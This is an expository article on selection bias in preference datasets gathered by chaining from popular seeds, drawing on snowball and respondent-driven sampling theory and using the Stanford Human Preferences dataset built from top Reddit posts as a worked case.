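# Selection bias in preference datasets gathered by chaining from popular seeds

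## Preference data, reward models and sampling by referral

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses and a label that records which response a judge preferred. Developers use these datasets to teach language models which kinds of answers people want. Like any sample, a preference dataset can suffer from selection bias. If the collection method makes some items more likely to be included than others, the dataset will differ systematically from the larger set it is meant to represent.

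Preference datasets are especially open to selection bias when the builder gathers prompts by starting from popular items, such as top-voted forum posts, well-known prompts or much-downloaded datasets, and following links or similarities to further items. Survey researchers have sampled people in the same way since the 1940s. This is called chain-referral sampling, because items already in the sample lead to the next ones, and it includes snowball sampling and respondent-driven sampling. Survey statisticians know a good deal about its errors, but little published work applies that knowledge to preference data, so part of the argument here relies on inferring from samples of people to samples of prompts.

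### One record and the model fitted to it

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert gives an example of a preference record, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with the letter g. The chosen poem opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule. The rejected poem opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and breaks it. Lambert got the rejected poem by leaving the rule out of the request, so no judge was needed to label the pair. More often, a person or another language model reads both responses and picks one. The chosen response only has to be better than the other, so they may both be wrong.

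A reward model is a model trained on such records to give a response to a prompt a numerical score. Lambert's RLHF Book, the textbook in question, describes the usual construction: a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number. Write r(x,a) for the score of response a to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, converts two scores into a probability:

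P(a preferred to b, given x) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 0.73. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices probable, by minimising the loss

L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(xᵢ,aᵢ) − r(xᵢ,bᵢ)),

where aᵢ is the chosen response in record i, bᵢ the rejected one, and n the number of records. If the chosen response leads by a point, the record adds 0.31 to the sum; if it trails by a point, 1.31.

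The loss is an average over the collected prompts, so each subject is weighted by its share of the records. Suppose nine tenths of the records concern programming and one tenth health. Then L = 0.9 × (average loss on programming) + 0.1 × (average loss on health), and a decrease of 0.01 in the programming loss offsets an increase of 0.09 in the health loss. If users in fact ask about the two subjects equally often, their average loss rises by 0.04 while L stays the same. The shares matter when the subjects compete for the same parameters or when one of them has only a handful of records, but would matter little if the model could fit both subjects perfectly from plentiful data.

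Technical papers can use the word "population" in a way that obscures the difference between the distribution that produced a dataset and the target population, which is the full set of prompts that the builders mean the dataset to represent. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes preference records as independent draws from a "true distribution" q and defines a population loss over q. Its experiments use records from a public dataset, Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, so q there is whatever distribution produced that dataset. A reward model can do well on q and badly on the target population.

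A high score for a response doesn't show that the reward model was trained on similar prompts. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt.

### Prompts, responses and judges

A preference dataset's annotations, instructions (the prompts) and response pairs can each be skewed separately. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides preference datasets into these three parts and varies one while holding the others fixed. Better annotation raised average benchmark scores by 1.78 points, better prompt selection by 1.07 and better response pairs by 2.46. These experiments addressed quality rather than representativeness, but the same division is useful for studying both.

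Annotators have received the most attention. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many preference judgments come from a very small pool of annotators, sometimes inside the developer's own organisation, and open calls for volunteers tend to attract researchers, AI enthusiasts and people from industrialised countries. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that whether more data corrects such bias depends on the kind of error. Neural networks tolerate a fair amount of random mislabelling, but a shift that pushes judgments in one direction across a whole class of prompts is indistinguishable from a preference during training.

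Skew in the responses is less obvious. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They recruited 15,000 people, nationally representative of five countries, and showed each of them 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60. For each prompt, participants chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had selected to span known differences in values. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. The models' English answers clustered around secular and self-expressive values and matched only 41% of the human preference scores. When four answers were sampled independently from one model, at least one fitted traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. Even a representative panel of judges cannot reveal a preference for a response that they are not offered.

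The study recruited its participants from a professional survey sample, and the researchers curated the 60 prompts themselves. This is fairly typical, and many developers disclose less. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found little about how Google selected prompts for Gemini 1.5 beyond a statement that the team was "striving for coverage of safety policies and use cases". Yet, as Lambert notes, the prompts dictate which topics a model trains on.

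Chaining mainly affects the prompts, since the links run from prompt to prompt or from post to post. It can also affect the answers and judgments indirectly. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for example, was collected by working outward from top Reddit posts. Each post comes with its answers and votes, so a chain that selects posts also selects who answered and who judged.

### From Merton's interviews to Heckathorn's coupons

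Handcock and Gile (2011), in *On the Concept of Snowball Sampling*, trace the practice to Columbia's Bureau of Applied Social Research in the 1940s. Paul Lazarsfeld's group there wanted to study how opinion leaders influence their followers, but an ordinary sample seldom included both a leader and one of that leader's followers. Robert Merton therefore asked people in a varied first sample to name those who influenced them, and the people they named were interviewed next. In 1954 Martin Trow followed friendships among men in Bennington, Vermont, to study support for Senator McCarthy. He started from arbitrarily chosen lists of employees and occupational groups, and said that the result was not representative. James Coleman's 1958 definition, now the standard reference, describes the same method, in which the interviewer uses a person's answers about their social ties to decide whom to interview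 next.

Goodman's *Snowball Sampling* (1961) formalized sampling by referral. The researcher draws a random sample and asks each person in it to name k others, such as their k best friends. The people named who are not yet in the sample form the first stage. Each of them names k others, and so on for s stages. Goodman wanted to estimate features of the network, such as the number of pairs who would name each other. Following links is efficient for that purpose. With k = 1, interviewing one further stage at least halved the variance compared with a plain random sample of the same expected size.

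Later researchers kept the name but dropped the random start. They were looking for people such as drug users or sex workers, for whom there is no sampling frame, meaning a list of the population from which to draw at random. Volz and Heckathorn (2008), in *Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling*, attribute the popularity of chain referral to the fact that it doesn't need such a list. But the first participants are whoever the researchers could find, and nobody can compute the probability of getting a particular sample.

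Douglas Heckathorn introduced respondent-driven sampling in 1997 to try to correct some of the bias in referral sampling. Participants receive a few coupons to pass to others in the same population, which limits how many people each can recruit and so makes the chains longer. They also report how many members of the population they know. Researchers can use these reports to make estimates for the whole population under certain assumptions, which may not hold.

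A *seed* is an item from which the chaining starts. A *wave* is all the items reached after the same number of links from the seeds, which are wave 0. *Degree* is the number of links an item has, and so the number of ways a chain can reach it; people with many acquaintances are therefore overrepresented in referral samples. *Homophily* is the tendency of links to join similar items. When it is strong, a chain that starts among students stays among students for a long time. *Is violence associated with increased risk behavior among MSM?* reports a health survey of men in nine Central American cities that started from two to eight seeds in each city. Its longest chains ran to between 7 and 19 waves.

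### Weighting by the inverse of the chance

The inclusion probability of an item, written π, is the chance that it ends up in the sample. If all items have the same inclusion probability, the sample average estimates the population average without bias. If the probabilities differ and the researcher knows them, the researcher can use a method that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952, which is to divide each sampled value by its inclusion probability, add up the results, and divide by the population size N. An item with a one-in-four chance of inclusion then counts four times, for itself and for three similar items that stayed out.

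In a population of three prompts, A has 60 words and is always sampled (π = 1). B has 40 words and is sampled half the time. C has 20 words and is sampled a quarter of the time, independently of B. The true average length is 40 words.

| Sample | Chance of this sample | Plain average | Horvitz-Thompson estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/8 | 60 | 20 |
| A, B | 3/8 | 50 | 46.7 |
| A, C | 1/8 | 40 | 46.7 |
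| A, B, C | 1/8 | 40 | 73.3 |
| Average over all samples | | 51.25 | 40 |

The unweighted average is too high because long prompts are more likely to be sampled. The weighted estimate is correct on average across samples, but no single sample gives the correct value, and the estimates range from 20 to 73. Larger samples reduce this variation, but rare items with large weights still add to it.

Chain referral adds two complications. The first is that the population size, N, is usually unknown. *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Gile and Handcock, 2009) gives the standard solution, which is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of N. In the example, this version is biased, averaging about 47, but the bias becomes small in large samples. The second complication is harder to deal with. The inclusion probabilities are also unknown, so researchers have to estimate them from a model of how the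 chain moves.

Some people's probability of selection may also be zero. Kim, Gile and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing snowball sampling and RDS*, simulated a cheap survey that starts from users of health services and stops after two waves, using the referral chains of earlier surveys as the network. In the Slovak data, with recipients of free condoms as the seeds, 92 of the 400 respondents were more than two links from any possible seed, so the short survey could never reach them. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of person who never appears in the sample.

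### From people to prompts

Survey statisticians developed these terms for sampling people, so the rough correspondence to data collection given below is an inference.

| Referral survey | Data collection |
|---|---|
| Person | Prompt or post |
| Friendship | Similarity between two items, or derivation of one from the other |
| Recruiter | Search function, or a language model that writes new prompts from old ones |
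| Seed | Top-voted post, well-known prompt, much-downloaded dataset |
| Degree | Number of items from which a search or a rewriting step can reach this one |
| Homophily | Tendency of links to stay within a topic, style or community |
| No sampling frame | No complete list of the prompts that users would send |

The last row needs a qualification because a company that runs a chatbot, unlike most other dataset builders, has something close to a sampling frame in its own logs.

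Chaining through a search function differs most from sampling by referral in how the next item is chosen. In the model that Gile and Handcock describe, a person with d contacts passes the chain to each of them with probability 1/d, so in the long run the chain visits people in proportion to their degree. A search function instead ranks posts, and the builder takes the top results. If the builder keeps five results per search, a post that ranks sixth in every search never enters the dataset, however many searches list it. If the ranking favours popular posts, popularity affects selection at every link as well as through the seeds.

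The same model requires links to be mutual. Friendship mostly meets this requirement, but similarity search often doesn't. For example, if three items lie on a line at positions 0, 3 and 4, the nearest neighbour of the first is the second, but the nearest neighbour of the second is the third. One-way links undermine the use of degree. If acquaintance is mutual, the number of people a respondent knows is also the number who could have recruited that respondent. In a search that returns k neighbours, every item has exactly k outgoing links, so the builder can't use that count to infer how many links lead in. Goodman's design is closer to this case, because it has people name k friends and does not require the friends to name them back. But it started from a random sample with a known sampling fraction, and popular seeds are not such a sample.

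Homophily also differs, because friends only tend to be alike, whereas a similarity search selects neighbours for being alike in whatever respect it measures. Such chains will therefore probably wander less than human ones. When a language model does the recruiting, the population itself is hard to define, because a prompt that the model writes did not exist before the chain reached it. Its inclusion probability is meaningful only once someone has specified which prompts the dataset is meant to cover.

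The standard theory assumes that a chain can return to the same person, but *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling* (2026) notes that in practice nobody completes the survey twice. Builders who remove duplicates from a dataset break the same assumption, no more seriously than surveys do. They also have an advantage over interviewers, because they can rerun the chain from different seeds and compare the results if the collection they searched is still available.

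## The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, built outward from top Reddit posts

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) consists of 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments. Both comments in a pair answer the same post, and a label records which one Reddit users preferred. Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky built it mainly to train reward models, and they found the posts by chaining outward from the most popular ones. They ask users to cite *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021), which predates SHP and is about measuring how hard a dataset is for a model. They describe how they collected the data in the dataset card, Stanford's documentation page for SHP, last updated in March 2023.

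The dataset card doesn't define a target population, so how biased SHP is depends on what a user wants it to represent. That could be every question in the forums its makers searched, or every question people might ask a chatbot. In the second case, the choice of forums also affects the bias.

### Eighteen forums and their top posts

Reddit consists of topic forums called subreddits, where users post questions, comment on them, and vote posts and comments up or down. The score of a post or comment is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes.

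The dataset's creators looked for well-moderated subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers and rules against harassment. They wanted posts that usually ask something, users who value answers for being helpful, and answers that rest on more than personal experience. The subreddit askscience met this last standard, but AskAmericans did not. The 18 subreddits they chose cover subjects such as cooking, engineering, law and academic life. None is devoted to programming, travel or personal relationships, although people ask chatbots about these subjects too.

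The dataset's makers used the 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time in each subreddit as seeds, because Reddit makes it very difficult to list posts beyond the top 1,000. This selection is more extreme in larger subreddits. The top 1,000 posts are a tenth of a subreddit with 10,000 posts, but a thousandth of one with a million.

To get past the limit, the makers used Reddit's search function to find the 25 posts most similar to each seed. They may have chosen 25 for convenience, since a request for a list of items returns 25 by default and 100 at most, according to redditclient's *Reddit's API documentation*. The searches brought the total to "up to 7500" distinct posts per subreddit.

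That total is surprisingly low, since a thousand searches with 25 results each would give 25,000 results. If the dataset had at most 7,500 distinct posts, including the 1,000 seeds, the searches added at most 6,500 new ones, an average of 6.5 per search. Many searches may have returned the same posts, or some may have returned fewer than 25. The makers may also have stopped once they had 7,500 posts, but they don't give the reason in the card.

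The explanation matters for prompt coverage. If every search returned 25 posts and none of them was a seed, each new post would have turned up in 3.8 searches on average, and the collection would cluster densely around the topics of the top posts. If the result lists were short, posts would repeat less, and the sample would be limited mostly by how few matches the search could find.

Estimating inclusion probabilities would require each post's degree, meaning the number of searches that returned it. The makers could have recorded this during collection. The published fields omit the degree, the post's score, the search that found the post, and whether it was a seed. Each record gives the post's Reddit ID, so a user could look up some of this information, but would have to rerun the searches to learn which ones returned the post.

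It's also unclear what "most similar" meant, because the card doesn't give the search terms or explain how Reddit ranked the results. Turnbull and Njoroge (2024), in *Learning to Rank @ Reddit*, described a search system that retrieved posts by keyword and ranked them using a handful of features. While developing a new ranking model for Reddit, they found that a post's votes or comment count added information that keyword matching lacked. Their talk came more than a year after SHP, so it is weak evidence about the search that SHP's makers used. But if votes did affect the ranking, the searches favoured popular posts too.

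The makers stopped after one wave, so every post in SHP is either a top post or one search away from one. Because the chain is so short, the sample still depends heavily on its seeds.

### What the filters removed

The dataset includes only text posts from before 2023 that had a score of at least 10, had never been edited and were not marked as adult content. Comments needed a score of at least 2, which means at least one more upvote than downvotes. The dataset excludes posts and comments by moderators and deleted users, as well as comments by the person who asked the question.

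The minimum post score probably removed few seeds, because nearly all of the top 1,000 posts in a forum with 100,000 subscribers will have more than 10 points. It would have mainly removed less popular posts that the search had found. The rule on editing may have removed some kinds of question more than others. People often edit a question to add a missing detail or report what happened next, which seems more likely with a legal dispute than with a question about black holes.

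Some selection by popularity is unavoidable in this kind of dataset. A post with a single comment yields no pair, and a comparison based on three votes is weak evidence of what readers prefer. Busy posts provide the most evidence about preferences, so it makes sense to collect labels from them, but their questions aren't necessarily typical.

Without the limit of 50 comments per post, a few busy posts would have dominated the dataset. The number of comments per post follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few posts have a great many, and a post with n usable comments can yield up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Even with the limit, a post with 50 usable comments can yield up to 1,225 pairs. It can then count for as much in training as 1,225 posts with two usable comments each.

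Seeds can therefore make up a much larger share of the pairs than of the posts. Suppose a subreddit has 1,000 seeds with eight usable comments each and 6,500 similar posts with three each. These numbers are invented, but top posts do tend to attract more comments. The seeds are 13% of the posts. Each seed has 28 possible pairs of comments and each similar post has three, so the seeds account for 28,000 of the 47,500 possible pairs, or 59%.

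Figures from one subreddit suggest that the number of posts was well below 7,500. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) used SHP's questions from explainlikeimfive, a forum for simple explanations. After filtering for length and formatting, the training pool had 3,786 posts and 18,013 pairs, or about 4.8 pairs per post. At that rate, the forum's 21,676 pairs would come from roughly 4,600 posts. The rest of the 7,500 either never turned up in a search or yielded no usable pair.

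### A quarter of the pairs are about cooking

The card lists the number of pairs from each subreddit. The shares below follow from those counts.

| Subreddit | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| askengineers | 62,888 | 16.3% |
| askculinary | 50,367 | 13.1% |
| askbaking | 47,647 | 12.4% |
| changemyview | 41,646 | 10.8% |
| askacademia | 35,253 | 9.1% |
| asksciencefiction | 32,945 | 8.5% |
| legaladvice | 23,287 | 6.0% |
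| explainlikeimfive | 21,676 | 5.6% |
| askscience | 15,192 | 3.9% |
| askphilosophy | 11,592 | 3.0% |
| askhr | 9,331 | 2.4% |
| askphysics | 8,360 | 2.2% |
| askdocs | 7,219 | 1.9% |
| askanthropology | 4,381 | 1.1% |
| askvet | 3,694 | 1.0% |
| askhistorians | 3,541 | 0.9% |
| askcarguys | 3,503 | 0.9% |
| asksocialscience | 3,041 | 0.8% |

The five largest subreddits hold 62% of the pairs, whereas an equal split would give each subreddit 5.6%. Askengineers has 21 times as many pairs as asksocialscience. The two cooking forums, askculinary and askbaking, hold 98,014 pairs, or 25% of the total. A reward model trained on all the pairs gives askbaking 6.6 times the weight of the medical questions in askdocs.

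The makers started with the same number of seeds in every subreddit and aimed for no more than 7,500 posts in each, so the size of a forum had little direct effect on its share. These shares must depend largely on how many posts the searches found, how many survived the filters, and how many usable comments each had, not on any estimate of what people ask about. In askhistorians, for example, strict moderators expect answers to cite sources, which probably leaves few comments to compare. Every record names its subreddit, so a user who knows what shares they want can reweight the forums, but reweighting can't restore posts that no search returned.

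### How scores and timestamps become labels

A higher score alone doesn't show that readers preferred a comment. Early comments get seen by more people and so have more chances to collect votes. The makers therefore used a pair only if the comment with the higher score was also the later one. It had less time to collect votes and still came out ahead, so they inferred that readers preferred it. (The card's numbered list of rules has the timing backwards, but its introduction and its definitions of the data fields agree on this version.)

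In one record from askculinary, a user wanted to separate ten pounds of raspberries down to the individual seeds and had been using tweezers. One commenter suggested Pectinex, an enzyme that breaks down cellulose. Another explained that raspberry stains fade and hoped that someone had taken photographs of a stained dress. The enzyme comment had 340 points and the other 166. Because the enzyme comment had the higher score and was posted later, it qualified as the preferred response, although the gap was only two seconds and can hardly have affected how many people saw each one.

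The timing rule adds further selection. If a post has three comments that scored 10, 20 and 30 in the order they were posted, all three pairs qualify, but if the scores are 30, 20 and 10, none does. Barring a tie in the timestamps, the first comment on a post can never be the preferred response, and the last can never be the rejected one. A post would reach the maximum of 1,225 pairs only if it had 50 comments and each scored higher than the one before. Questions that somebody answered well quickly will therefore contribute fewer pairs, and the best answers to them may appear only as rejected responses or not at all.

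This matters mainly if early and late answers differ in other ways, and they may. An early answer is perhaps more likely to be short, and a late one can correct or add to what others have written. A reward model could then learn features of late answers along with those of good ones. A researcher could test this conjecture by comparing the timestamps and lengths of comments in SHP with those in complete threads.

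SHP's makers intended the labels to reflect helpfulness. They warn that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that SHP is unsuitable for teaching a model to avoid harm, since they chose forums with little toxic content. The voters are also unrepresentative. Reddit users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, and *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimated that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on the items they view.

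### Herding among voters

Reddit voters can see the current score, which influences their votes. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik and colleagues (2013) measured this effect in a randomised experiment on a social news site that MIT News described as similar to Reddit. Over five months, they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments. An artificial positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average. Users tended to correct an artificial negative rating.

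In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran similar experiments on Reddit. They gave one random upvote or downvote to about two thirds of a sample of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, then checked the scores four days later. A random downvote reduced a comment's final score by 37% on average. A random upvote made no reliable difference to the average comment score, but scores were so skewed that a few very popular comments had a large effect on the averages, and some statistical tests did detect an increase. The comments came from posts that were rising on Reddit's front page, so the effect could be a different size in a specialist forum.

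Herding of this kind biases the labels in SHP. Two equally good comments can end up with very different scores because one received an early downvote. The timing rule doesn't correct this, since it only accounts for earlier comments' head start. The dataset's makers acknowledge that the labels might have been different if users had voted independently, without seeing the score.

Herding in comment votes is a separate problem from selection bias. It would affect comment scores even if the makers had drawn posts at random from the 18 subreddits, and private voting would still leave SHP made up of popular posts and their neighbours. Herding in votes on the posts themselves does affect selection, because those votes determined which posts became seeds. In the same experiments, a random upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and raised the probability of reaching 2,000 points by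 25%. Some posts in the top 1,000 are probably there partly through early luck. This makes the seeds somewhat less distinctive than a list of the most interesting questions would be, but many people still voted for them.

### Accuracy on held-out posts

The makers report that FLAN-T5-xl, a language model with three billion parameters, predicts the preferred comment in 72–73% of test pairs after fine-tuning on all the training data. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 80% across subreddits.

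They also released two models, described in Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large* and *SteamSHP-XL*. Both read a post with two responses and output "A" or "B" to indicate the better one. To use either as a reward model, a developer leaves the second response empty and takes the probability of "A" as the first response's score. The training data combined SHP with helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose between machine-written replies. From SHP, they used only pairs in which one comment had at least twice the score of the other, and no more than five pairs from each post. This left 125,000 of 392,000 training examples and worked better than using them all. They introduced the five-pair limit to prevent overfitting, but it also greatly reduces the advantage of busy posts.

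SteamSHP-Large, the smaller model, was right on 72.0% of test pairs overall, and SteamSHP-XL on 72.8%. The results for small subreddits are very noisy. On asksocialscience, the smaller model scored 82.3% and the larger one 73.1%, which would fit 107 and 95 right answers on a test of 130 pairs. A score from 130 pairs would have a margin of error of about seven points either way even if all the pairs were independent, and pairs from the same post are not.

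The differences between large subreddits are more reliable, and they don't follow the number of training pairs. The two models scored 67% on askbaking and about 80% on legaladvice, which has half as many training pairs. Both test sets contain more than a thousand pairs. Overrepresentation didn't make baking preferences easy to predict, possibly because the answers are closer in quality. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) suggests the same reason for lower preference accuracy on SHP than on HH-RLHF, since SHP compares comments that two people wrote independently and the differences are often subtle.

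None of these figures measures how well the models would do on ordinary questions from the same forums. The training set contains 90% of each subreddit's posts, and the rest are divided between the validation and test sets. No post appears in more than one set, but all of them came from the same seeds and searches, so a seed can be in the training set while several of its nearest neighbours are in the test set. Accuracy is therefore likely to be somewhat higher on the test set than on a random sample of posts.

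The dataset's makers warn that a model will perform poorly on a subreddit unrelated to the one it trained on, for example if it trains on askculinary and is tested on askcarguys, but they don't report a figure. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran a similar test in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained language models on preferences from askengineers, had them answer questions from both askengineers and askculinary, and asked another model whether each answer was better than the preferred Reddit comment. Results on the two forums were mostly similar, and sometimes better on askculinary.

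This doesn't contradict the warning, which is about predicting which comment readers prefer. Karouzos and colleagues measured the quality of written answers. Before any preference training, their Llama model beat the Reddit comment on 55% of engineering questions and 61% of cooking questions, and their OLMo model did so on 61% and 57%. Because these rates already differed between the two forums, a gap after training can't be attributed to training alone.

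A random sample of posts would provide a better test of SHP's coverage. CAT4SMR's *Data Capture Field Notes* explain that Reddit's official interface can't list every post, but posts have consecutive ID numbers, so a researcher can generate the numbers and request each post directly. Drawing the numbers at random would give a random sample of all Reddit posts, from which the researcher could keep those in the 18 subreddits. Most draws would fall outside those subreddits, because the numbering runs across the whole site. The card also mentions Pushshift, an archive that published complete copies of Reddit on a regular schedule. A sampling frame of sorts therefore existed when the makers built SHP, but the card reports no comparison with it. Such a comparison has since become more expensive. According to the notes for *Reddit blackout announcements*, a dataset from June 2023, Reddit's new prices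 put this kind of scraping out of reach for researchers without outside funding.

### SHP-2 and use in 2025 and 2026

A later and much larger version, *SHP-2*, has 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 sites on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* repository stores the Reddit and StackExchange data in separate folders, so users can leave either out. The added subreddits cover some of the subjects missing from the original dataset, including travel and web development.

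It isn't clear whether the makers found the SHP-2 posts in the same way, because the dataset's card doesn't mention top posts or searches for similar ones, or describe another method. The card repeats the minimum scores and the limit of 50 comments for Reddit. For StackExchange it describes looser rules, with a minimum post score of 5 and no limit on comments. These popularity thresholds apply however the posts were found, but a user would have to ask the makers or check the data to learn whether SHP-2 also has the clustering that comes from chaining.

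Researchers still use the original SHP for training and testing. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) trained on a mixture of eight preference datasets, with SHP supplying 93,301 of about 796,000 pairs, or 12%. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, call SHP "widely used" and include it among four datasets from which they select a tenth of the pairs for training. They keep the pairs that an already trained model finds hardest to tell apart. This criterion can agree with the makers' advice to keep pairs with a large difference in score, because a pair may have a clear winner among voters and still be hard for a model. Both methods choose among the pairs that SHP already contains, so neither can add the kinds of question that it lacks.

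Test results on SHP depend on its mix of forums. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses SHP to evaluate a method that steers a model's answers during generation. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) evaluates another such method on 1,000 examples drawn at random from the SHP test set. A sample of that size would include about 223 examples from the two cooking forums and about 10 from asksocialscience. An improvement on cooking questions would therefore raise the average about 22 times as much as an equal improvement on social science questions.

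## Respondent-driven sampling and the effect of seeds and homophily

Respondent-driven sampling has the best-developed theory of any chain-referral method, and researchers have tested it on populations whose make-up they already knew. Health agencies use it to estimate how common HIV is among people who inject drugs, sex workers and men who have sex with men. *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects* (Rohe, 2015) cites more than 460 studies in 69 countries.

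Crawford, Aronow and colleagues (2015), in *Identification of homophily and preferential recruitment in respondent-driven sampling*, describe a fairly typical survey in Hartford, Connecticut. The researchers began with six people who injected drugs. They paid each participant $25 for an interview and $10 for each of up to three eligible people the participant recruited. Participants in such surveys recruit others with uniquely coded coupons, so the researchers can tell who recruited whom. The Hartford chains reached 527 people.

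Researchers usually observe only the participants' answers, who recruited whom, and how many contacts each participant reported. To estimate characteristics of the whole population from these data, they need a model of how recruitment spreads through the network.

### Why seeds matter less in later waves

The standard model is a random walk through mutual contacts, in which each person recruits exactly one other at random.

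Once the chain visits people in proportion to their degree, it continues to do so. Let T be the sum of everyone's degrees, and suppose that the chain is currently at each person with probability d/T, where d is that person's degree. Each of that person's d contacts is equally likely to come next, so each receives a probability of d/T × 1/d = 1/T from that person. Someone with five contacts receives 1/T from each, for a total of 5/T, which is again their degree divided by T.

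A chain gradually approaches the same pattern from any seed if two conditions hold. The network must be connected, so that the chain can reach anyone from anyone else. It must also not consist of two groups with links only between the groups, because the chain would then alternate between them forever.

Under the model, a chain may not reach equilibrium within a realistic number of waves. Gile and Handcock think it unreasonable to expect each individual's chance of selection to settle in a survey of the usual length. The shares of broad groups, such as infected and uninfected people, may settle sooner, and researchers usually want to estimate these shares.

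### Weighting five people by degree

If the chain has settled, a person's chance of selection at any step is p = d/T. The weighted average from the previous theory is Σ(z/p)/Σ(1/p), where z is the value of interest. Substituting d/T for p puts a factor of T in both sums, and it cancels. The result is the Volz-Heckathorn estimator:

Σ(z/d) / Σ(1/d).

Suppose a survey reaches five people, and z is 1 for those who have some trait and 0 for the others.

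| Person | Degree d | Trait z | 1/d | z/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| E | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 3 | 1.10 | 0.40 |

Three of the five people have the trait, but the estimate is 0.40/1.10, or 36%. The people with the trait tend to have many contacts, so the chain was more likely to reach them.

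The estimate depends only on relative degrees, so it would stay the same if all five people reported twice as many contacts as they have. But an error in person A's report alone can change it substantially, because A carries 45% of the total weight. If A really has four contacts, the estimate rises to 47%.

The weights correct for the fact that chains favour well-connected people. They do nothing about a sample that still resembles its seeds.

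### Two groups with few referrals between them

Goel and Salganik (2009), in *Respondent-driven sampling as Markov chain Monte Carlo*, studied this problem in a population of two equal groups. Everyone is equally well connected, but a referral crosses to the other group with only a small probability c. Yan, Hanlon and colleagues (2018), in *Asymptotic Seed Bias in Respondent-driven Sampling*, used the same model with c = 0.05. In their example, one group has HIV and the other doesn't, so the true HIV rate is 50%.

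Let s be the expected share of one wave that belongs to the seed's group. The next wave's share consists of the 95% of referrals from that group that stay and the 5% from the other group that cross over:

0.95s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.05 + 0.9s.

Subtracting 0.5 from both sides shows that the distance from an even split shrinks by a factor of 0.9 in each wave. The seed's group therefore makes up 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^k of wave k. The factor 0.9 is λ, the second eigenvalue of the referral probability matrix. In this model λ equals 1 − 2c, and in general it measures how slowly the seed's influence fades.

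The same formula gives the figures for weaker homophily.

| Chance of staying in the group | λ | Wave 1 | Wave 5 | Wave 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 75% | 52% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 95% | 80% | 67% |

With moderate homophily, five waves are enough to remove most of the seed's influence. At a homophily of 0.95, two thirds of the tenth wave still comes from the seed's group. Weighting by degree can't correct this because everyone has the same degree, so the Volz-Heckathorn estimate equals the plain average.

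A divide between two groups can reduce precision even when both include people with the trait. Goel and Salganik gave an example in which 10% of one group and 30% of the other were infected, and a tenth of referrals crossed between the groups. A single chain of 500 people then estimated the overall infection rate about as precisely as a random sample of 335. They also showed that a population of many small cliques, each belonging to one of two types, can produce exactly the same estimates as the two-group population, though the divide is harder to notice. A collection of prompts on hundreds of narrow topics probably resembles the cliques more than two large groups.

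### The critical threshold

In real surveys, people often recruit two or three others, so the sample branches. Branching keeps the survey going when some participants recruit nobody, but it makes chains shorter for a given sample size and leaves more people with a recent recruiter in common. When Goel and Salganik added the branching pattern of a survey in two Mexican cities to their example, the sample of 500 was only as precise as a random sample of 136.

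Past a certain rate of branching, extra participants add very little. Let m be the average number of people each participant recruits. Wave k then has about m^k members, and if they were independent, the random error in their average would shrink like 1/√(m^k). The influence of the seed shrinks like λ^k. If λ is greater than 1/√m, the seed's influence fades more slowly than ordinary random error. Squaring and rearranging gives the condition

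m > 1/λ².

For λ = 0.9, the threshold is 1/0.81, or 1.23 recruits each.

The design effect is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance from a random sample of the same size. Rohe proved that below the threshold, the design effect levels off as the sample grows, while above the threshold it keeps increasing. If λ = 0.9 and each participant recruits two others, his formula implies that halving the standard error takes about 96 times as many participants, compared with four times as many for a random sample.

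The estimates can also form two clusters. If one seed recruits two people, each recruits two more, and so on for nine waves, the sample contains 1,023 people. The two-group formula implies that, on average, 72% of them belong to the seed's group, so a survey tends to estimate an HIV rate near 72% if its seed is HIV-positive and near 28% if its seed is HIV-negative.

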